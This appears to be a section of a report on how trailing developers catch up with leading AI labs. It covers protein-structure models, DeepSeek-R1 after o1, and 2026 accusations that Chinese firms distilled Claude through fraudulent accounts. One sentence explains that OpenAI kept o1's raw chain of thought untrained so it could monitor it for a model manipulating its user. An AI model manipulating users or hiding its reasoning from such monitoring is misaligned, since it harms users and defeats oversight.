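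The team, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, didn't know how DeepMind had combined these ideas, so it tried many ways of passing information between parts of a network. A two-track version clearly beat trRosetta, the group's earlier program and the next best method at CASP14. The team then added a third track for the three-dimensional structure, so information could flow between sequence, distances and coordinates throughout the calculation, and called the result RoseTTAFold.

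RoseTTAFold was competing in CAMEO, a continuous blind test, by 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the conference. Over the next five weeks it outperformed every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins. In mid-June the group posted a preprint, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network* (2021). Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, found the improvement impressive, "if not quite yet at AlphaFold2 level". The finished paper appeared on 15 July, the day DeepMind published its own paper and code.

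Baek and colleagues found that RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins. They suggest that DeepMind may have had a better architecture or training objective, and that their own hardware limited the size of the models they could try. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins, so they trained on pieces of up to 260 amino acids and combined the predictions. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days to predict a single structure. For a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, RoseTTAFold needed an hour and a half to search for related sequences, then about ten minutes on one gaming graphics card to predict the structure.

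RoseTTAFold was slightly below the frontier but still very useful. Baek and colleagues used its predictions with X-ray measurements to solve four protein structures that earlier attempts had failed to solve, while predictions from trRosetta failed on all four. RoseTTAFold could also predict how several proteins fit together.

Baker's group could work this quickly from hints alone because it had spent years on the problem and had finished second at CASP14. A less experienced team with the same conference notes would probably have taken much longer. DeepMind's release in July 2021 saved such teams far more work, because they could run AlphaFold 2 itself. But as *HelixFold* (2022) points out, DeepMind released only the software for making predictions. Anyone who wanted to retrain the model or change its design had to rebuild the training software. *HelixFold*, published a year after DeepMind's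 paper, describes one such effort.

### AlphaFold 3: six months without the code

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. According to Quanta Magazine, it was about 76% accurate at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 42% for the latest RoseTTAFold and 52% for the best alternative.

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024 in Abramson, Adler and colleagues' *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024). This time the description was detailed, with extensive pseudocode (step-by-step instructions in no particular programming language) in the supplement, but DeepMind withheld the code and weights and instead offered a free website for non-commercial use. According to a *Nature* report in Human Progress' *AI protein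 prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the site limited the number and types of predictions and excluded potential drugs, which Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop. Scientists protested that they couldn't reproduce the work. More than 500 had signed an open letter by the time DeepMind promised, within days of publication, to release the model for academic use in six months.

| Date in 2024 | Release | Terms |
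|---|---|---|
| 8 May | AlphaFold 3 paper | Pseudocode and a limited website |
| 30 August | HelixFold3, from the Chinese company Baidu | Code and weights, non-commercial |
| By October | Chai-1, from the start-up Chai Discovery | Weights and prediction code, commercial use allowed |
| 11 November | AlphaFold 3 code | Non-commercial; weights for academics on request |
| Later in November | Boltz-1, from a team led by MIT researchers | Weights, training code and data, commercial use allowed |

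Baidu took less than four months to build its own version of AlphaFold 3. In *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) claimed accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's for common types of molecule. Baidu's researchers had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2, so they had more to work from than AlphaFold 3's pseudocode.

The best-documented copy is Boltz-1, described in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024). Its developers began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the supplement to its paper, then changed several parts, including the order of some operations. They trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally measured molecular structures, using DeepMind's cut-off date of 30 September 2021. They added about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold,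 an academic project that had rebuilt AlphaFold 2, and used public databases and software to find related sequences.

Wohlwend and colleagues compared Boltz-1, Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 on 541 recent structures and 66 from an earlier CASP contest, and found that the three models performed about equally well. On the main tests of how proteins attach to each other and to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better overall, probably because DeepMind had extra training data for RNA and DNA. It also made fewer physically impossible predictions. About 58% of its top predictions for the recent structures passed every physical check, against 43% for Boltz-1 and 27% for Chai-1. A later version, Boltz-1x, corrects such errors during prediction, and 97% of its predictions passed.

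Later tests suggest the copies didn't match AlphaFold 3 at everything. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, describes a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 47.9% of attempts to fit antibodies to their targets, well ahead of the other models. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, also from 2026, still places Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3 in accuracy. As with RoseTTAFold, the small gap came with a lead in a related skill. Boltz-2 also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which drug designers need and AlphaFold 3 doesn't provide.

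These dates allow a rough estimate of catch-up acceleration. Academics were due to get DeepMind's code in November, so HelixFold3 gave them the capability about two and a half months earlier. Drug companies couldn't use either DeepMind's code or HelixFold3 commercially. Ouyang, writing for MIT's Jameel Clinic, says the team built Boltz-1 so that companies could use an equivalent too. Chai-1 already allowed commercial predictions, but Boltz-1 also let companies retrain and modify the model. How much time this saved them is uncertain, because several groups were working on comparable code.

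### What each kind of release added

GPT-3 took much longer to copy than AlphaFold 2, even though OpenAI's paper gave more detail than DeepMind's presentation at CASP14. Baker's group came close to AlphaFold 2 within months. Cottier was 85% confident that no academic group, very small company, independent group or state lab had built a GPT-3-like model on its own in the two years after the GPT-3 paper.

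The most likely reason is the amount of compute needed. A university laboratory had enough to train protein models several times and discover by experiment what DeepMind hadn't disclosed, while few groups had enough to attempt GPT-3 even once. Efficient methods further reduced the compute needed for protein models. Wohlwend and colleagues trained Boltz-1 with about a quarter of the computing time that AlphaFold 3 had required. This was still a lot of compute, so they tested their design changes on a smaller model first.

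In 2022, small companies also matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 within months. Training one of their models, Stable Diffusion, took about a sixth as much computation as training GPT-3, on chips about six times as efficient, so it cost perhaps a thirty-sixth as much.

Apart from the difference in compute, protein researchers had a public archive of known structures to train on, and blind tests that showed within weeks whether a copy worked. There was no equally good test for language models, which is partly why people still disagreed about OPT-175B after it had matched GPT-3 on benchmarks. The GPT-3 case is also dated, since many more companies now own enough chips for a large training run and recent lags are much shorter than 23 months.

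Code mattered less than a good description when the follower was skilled. Withholding AlphaFold 3's code for six months delayed Baidu by less than four months, and Cottier estimates that lacking GPT-3's code caused a delay of only weeks or a few months. Baidu found with AlphaFold 2 that code for making predictions was a poor substitute for training code. Data saved followers the most work when another team had already processed it. The MIT team could reuse OpenFold's predicted structures instead of generating its own, much as Meta reused the Pile. A shortage of public data can limit both followers and the leader. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five drug companies joined to train a newer open model, OpenFold3, on structures from their private collections.

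Public weights let people who would never have trained a large model use one. Cottier calculated that running BLOOM for a day on rented chips would produce 150 million words for about $240, while the same amount from GPT-3 through OpenAI's service would cost $4,000. He estimated that the compute for even the largest worthwhile use of such a model would cost only about a fifth as much as the compute to develop one. But he found little sign that OPT-175B or BLOOM helped the leading labs build their next models faster. Google and DeepMind already had better models by the time those weights were public.

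## Reasoning models: from o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and open recipes

When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it disclosed much less than it had about GPT-3. It published scores and a general description, but not the method. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and explained how it had trained the model.

Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The main technique is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training raises the probability of the kinds of attempt that earn a reward. A long chain gives the model room to check a result, correct a mistake or start again with another approach. Each answer takes more compute, but the model solves more hard problems.

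### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and published scores for both models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 9% of the 2024 problems, o1-preview solved 45%, and o1 solved 74%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the three models scored 51%, 73% and 77%.

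Trailing developers learned from OpenAI's o1 announcement that the company had applied large-scale reinforcement learning to chains of thought, and that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. OpenAI published o1-preview's chains of thought for several problems, but not the algorithm, the training problems or the weights.

OpenAI showed customers only a summary of each chain of thought. It wanted to monitor the raw text for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating its user, so it chose not to train that text to look acceptable and didn't want users to see it. It also cited "competitive advantage". A rival with enough raw chains could train its own model on them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that DeepSeek later needed only a limited amount of training on chains of thought to turn an ordinary model into a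 competent reasoner.

Other developers had to guess how o1 worked. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) mentions some attempts to replicate it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution, and others with several models working together. The field had no clear founding paper until R1's release and relied on "potentially misleading blog posts", according to *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, an Interconnects newsletter post written the day after the release.

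Some developers made progress anyway. Before the end of 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview without explaining its method. The model solved 50% of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview, but scored only 55% on GPQA Diamond. Google offered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and, unlike OpenAI, let customers collect the model's chains of thought.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of its December 2024 model trained only to predict text.

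For each question in mathematics, programming, science or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. Software then compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming questions, ran the code against tests. Correct answers earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning and answer in the required format, so nobody had to write or grade the reasoning.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others to the same question. If *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, its advantage is

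*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one update. Unlike PPO, an older method, GRPO does not train a second model of similar size to predict rewards.

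If all 16 answers are wrong, none of them is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right. Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty in making R1 work was in building DeepSeek's strong, cheap base model.

Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 itself in four stages:

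1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on several thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, after people and another model had rewritten them to be readable.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
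4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that o1 is ahead on six. Companies tend to publish results that favour their own models, so Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still slightly better overall. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were new, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%. The gap was larger on short factual questions, where R1 scored 30% and o1 47%. R1 had roughly caught up with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but the evidence that it had caught up in other skills is weaker, as the WeirdML results also suggest.

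DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and train other models on its outputs. It did not release the training data or, as Interconnects noted, most details of its reinforcement-learning software. The January paper also left out basic settings, such as how many answers DeepSeek used for each update. Epoch AI guessed about 65,000 when it estimated the cost of the training. DeepSeek reported 512 in a revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025.

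### What the compute estimates show

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its figure for o1, 4 × 10²⁵, is a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the base models, and is weak evidence of how much less compute reasoning training took once others knew it worked.

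Most of R1's compute also went into its base model. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.3 million. Guo and colleagues report that all the training that turned it into R1 cost $294,000, assuming each Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero used 512 of these chips for 198 hours, and training R1 used them for about another 80. Together, the two runs took less than 12 of the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

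These figures exclude salaries and most of the experiments, including DeepSeek's initial tests of the method on a smaller model. Still, a developer that already had a strong base model could easily afford the final runs. It lacked the knowledge of what to run, which a paper can supply.

Reasoning ability may have been unusually cheap to copy in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, the commentator thezvi argues that R1 appeared when developers had barely begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning, so a competitive training run still cost little. In thezvi's view, it was clear within two weeks that American labs remained ahead. OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger successor to o1. Thezvi's account fits the earlier finding that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

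### Smaller models trained on R1's outputs

DeepSeek also released six smaller models. It made them by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third training stage, without reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores in per cent. MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems of varying difficulty, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems.

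| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
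| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 14-billion-weight model, which has about a fiftieth as many weights as R1, scores only 3 to 4 points lower than the 32-billion one on the harder tests. Scores drop more sharply below that size. The 7-billion model scores 14 points lower than the 14-billion one on AIME, 10 lower on GPQA Diamond and 15 lower on LiveCodeBench, though it is almost as good on the easier problems in MATH-500. The smallest model solves three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but does much worse on science and programming.

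Size is probably the main reason the two smallest Qwen models do worse on science and programming. Both started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which might also contribute, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had no such specialisation and its science and programming scores are close to those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Testing only standard mathematics would have made the small models look much closer to R1 than they are.

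Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning in the style of R1-Zero brought it to 47% on AIME and 55% on GPQA Diamond, about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba had built without DeepSeek's paper. Fine-tuning on R1's outputs brought it to 73% and 62%. For a team limited to a model of that size, R1's outputs were therefore considerably more useful than its training method. A team could also combine the two by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled model, which DeepSeek expected to help substantially but left for others to try.

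### Open datasets and recipes

University groups and small companies soon published their own reasoning data and training code. The *s1* project, led by researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, looked for the simplest method that would work. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including mathematics contests and Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. They used Google's Gemini to produce a chain of thought and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They sampled 1,000 of these across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long chains of thought.

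Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The team also introduced "budget forcing", a way to control how long the model reasons. When the model is about to stop, the software blocks the stop signal and adds "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared *s1* with other 32-billion-weight models. The scores are again in per cent.

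| Model | Reasoning examples | Source of the examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None added | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
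| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Training on 1,000 examples almost doubled the Qwen model's AIME score. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and budget forcing helped the model solve two more. The small dataset left *s1* 16 points behind DeepSeek's distilled model on AIME and 14 points behind o1-preview in science.

The team also tested other ways of selecting 1,000 examples. Choosing them at random, only for the length of their chains, or only for variety lowered AIME scores by around 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, so careful selection mainly saved training time. A follower with the full collection could have reached about the same score with more compute. The chains of thought also didn't have to be right, as an automatic grader judged only 54% of the 1,000 solutions correct.

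The scores of Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B suggest how much R1's outputs added. Both projects used 17,000 examples, but Sky-T1's came from QwQ-32B-Preview and Bespoke-32B's came from R1. Bespoke-32B solved six more AIME problems but was barely better at science. The teams may have made other choices differently, so R1 may not account for the whole gain. The *s1* team later replaced Gemini's chains of thought with R1's in s1.1 and described the result as better.

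Larger open projects followed. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, June 2025) examined how to design reasoning datasets, and its 50 authors included two from *s1*. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, later released Olmo 3. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its training included distillation, but other improvements also contributed, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in training text as an upper bound on distillation's effect.

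By 2026 researchers were building on these recipes. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which continues the *s1* work, treats budget forcing as a first step towards systems that use less compute for training and more for searching for solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), an August survey, describes s1.1 alongside commercial models such as EXAONE-4.0, from the Korean company LG. LG trained EXAONE-4.0 to answer either directly or after explicit reasoning, and its smallest version has 1.2 billion weights.

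### Which followers each release helped

OpenAI's announcement probably helped developers that already had strong models, skilled staff and enough chips by showing them that long chains of thought were worth pursuing. Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot all had reasoning models by 20 January 2025, the day Moonshot released Kimi 1.5 and DeepSeek released R1. Epoch AI heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement.

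The time the announcement saved any of them is much harder to estimate. DeepSeek published GRPO early in 2024, months before o1, and used it to train models in mathematics. V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, so DeepSeek was probably working on the base model before OpenAI announced o1. If so, o1 can have brought forward only the reasoning stage. Without o1, DeepSeek might have reached that stage a few weeks later, or it might have spent another year on other ideas. Epoch AI's view that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024 suggests a short delay. The date DeepSeek began training R1-Zero would help settle the question, but the company hasn't published it.

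DeepSeek may also have used OpenAI's models more directly. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected this, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained answers from those models. If the July 2024 cut-off for that data is accurate, none of those answers came from o1. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said that other labs' replications suggest DeepSeek's recipe works without OpenAI's examples. The replications make DeepSeek's account plausible but don't prove it.

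R1's release helped a much wider group of users and researchers. Users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September 2025. They could also pay DeepSeek $2.20 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Researchers gained a working method to study. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, said that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

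The release also changed what other companies were willing to publish. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese developers followed DeepSeek in releasing weights, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. An estimate of how much R1 helped followers catch up should include some of the help they got from these later releases. But thezvi believes that R1 also pushed leading labs to show their models' chains of thought and to release models sooner. The visible chains of thought gave followers more to copy, while the earlier releases may have helped the leaders stay ahead.

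R1 mattered less to teams training small models than its scores suggest, because they could get chains of thought from other models. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the first version of *s1* on Gemini's chains of thought, and the Sky-T1 team used QwQ-32B-Preview's. Without R1, such teams would still have had reasoning models in early 2025, but somewhat worse ones. Hiding o1's chains of thought gave OpenAI little protection once Google sold access to a similar model that showed its own.

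The open recipes mostly helped groups too small to run large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and Moonshot already had stronger models and had little to gain from 1,000 examples, but a university laboratory could in an afternoon turn an ordinary open-weight model into one that beat o1-preview at contest mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* takes the success of so small a dataset as evidence that the pretrained model already had the ability and the examples only brought it out. On that view, most of the credit belongs to Alibaba, which trained and released Qwen. But the laboratory would not have had a reasoning model without the examples, and producing them took far less money than training Qwen. A dataset's low cost therefore doesn't show how much time it saves a follower.

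## Learning from a rival's outputs: the campaigns against Claude

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models but keeps their weights private. During 2026 the company accused several Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. University teams had already trained small models on thousands of answers from Gemini or R1, but Anthropic describes campaigns that collected many millions. If its account is right, trailing developers can gain a great deal from a leading lab even when it publishes nothing.

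### Anthropic's account of February 2026

The first accusations appear in Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies broke its terms of service.

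| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, and answering politically sensitive questions in ways that satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning (working through a task in many steps), tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
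| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, and using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for 1%. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value, since *s1* almost doubled a model's AIME score with 1,000 training examples.

Claude's grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing, where software can't check the answer. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have covered only a small part of a full training run such as R1-Zero's, which took 5.3 million answers (10,400 updates of 512 answers each). DeepSeek might instead have used Claude's grades to train its own grading model, though Anthropic doesn't say so.

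Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours to collect training data, although it still had to train a model on that data. By contrast, OpenAI's rivals had to wait about seven months after GPT-3 was finished for a paper describing it.

This account comes entirely from Anthropic. The company says it identified each developer with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the counts. It could see what these customers asked, but had much less evidence of what they did with the answers. Anthropic also used the post to argue for controls on exporting advanced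 chips to China, and it has a commercial interest in those controls because they hold back its competitors.

The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic and pointed to accusations about its own data collection (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. The criticism is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the three companies copied Claude.

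Other American companies have made similar claims. OpenAI told US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Just Security adds that Google had seen attempts to copy Gemini. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. These claims make Anthropic's account more believable, though they all come from companies with a stake in the outcome.

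### Larger claims and the dispute over Kimi K3

Anthropic's later figures are much higher. Tom's Hardware reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 accounts. In September it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu (Z.ai) in June and July.

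The September figures add up to about 190 million, almost twelve times February's total, though better detection may explain some of the increase. The two figures for Alibaba are hard to compare. The later one is five times as high but covers only about 3,500 accounts, so Anthropic may have been counting different campaigns.

Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to fine-tune three versions of its Qwen model. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help build training software and to study model architecture. Such help speeds up a follower's research even if the follower never trains on the answers.

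The US government made a more specific allegation on 22 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, to develop K3. He also claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's newest chips and had used others in Thailand, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used Fable's outputs in K3.

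Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's outputs aren't protected by copyright.

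If Xian's dates are right, Moonshot can't have built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, because training a model that large takes much longer than those dates allow. But it could have fine-tuned K3 on those answers at a late stage. DeepSeek's final reinforcement-learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in total, and fine-tuning on a set of examples can be much quicker. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 in April or May, but this too is unconfirmed.

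There is better evidence that Moonshot used text from some version of Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Models can start doing this when developers fine-tune them on Claude's answers. Greenblatt's result doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text or how much it improved K3. Some of the text could also have come from web pages where other people had posted Claude's answers.

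Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the allegation in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, and calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development strategy.

Parts of their account are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates for the copying would still be wrong.

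Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law.

More neutral evidence comes from documents written by Chinese researchers and companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other records and found that training on American models' outputs had spread from academic experiments into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and using them to build 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model.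 The documents show that the practice is common, but they can't confirm Anthropic's totals or the claim about K3.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

### How far a tenth of the leader's compute can go

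In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Epoch AI essay discussed earlier, Anson Ho weighs the three ways a developer could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Ho points out that each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Ho concludes that leaders probably invent better methods faster than followers do. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, which favours the leader. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A follower could still innovate faster, because a shortage of compute gives it a reason to try risky ideas that might save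 a lot of it, and DeepSeek's GRPO shows that such companies can produce good research.

Ho also cites an economic study to support his view that copying the leader's methods probably can't offset a tenfold disadvantage. In that study, a company's market value rose by 2–3% when other companies working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor substitute for compute efficiency, as Ho admits, but the effect is far from tenfold. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from having to find out what works.

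Training on the leader's outputs looks more promising. Ho estimates that, without distillation, the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach their scores on GPQA Diamond, and at least a hundred times as much on MATH. Because the saving seems to depend heavily on the test, he also looked for evidence across a wider range of skills. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

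A follower also doesn't need a huge amount of data. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens. Ho calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

Ho concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, while keeping a broad range of skills. A follower that wants only one narrow skill could save much more. He stresses that the evidence is weak. Some of the savings he compares are in training data and others in model size, and it isn't clear how either translates into compute.

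For example, if a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, a fourfold saving would reduce the gap it has to close from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2.5. Putting 2.5 into the earlier formula for an unaided follower's wait gives a rough number of months, assuming the follower's budget stays constant and the leader sells access from the start.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait without copying | Wait with a fourfold saving | Months saved |
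|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months | 15 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 5 months | 7 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 3 months | 4 |

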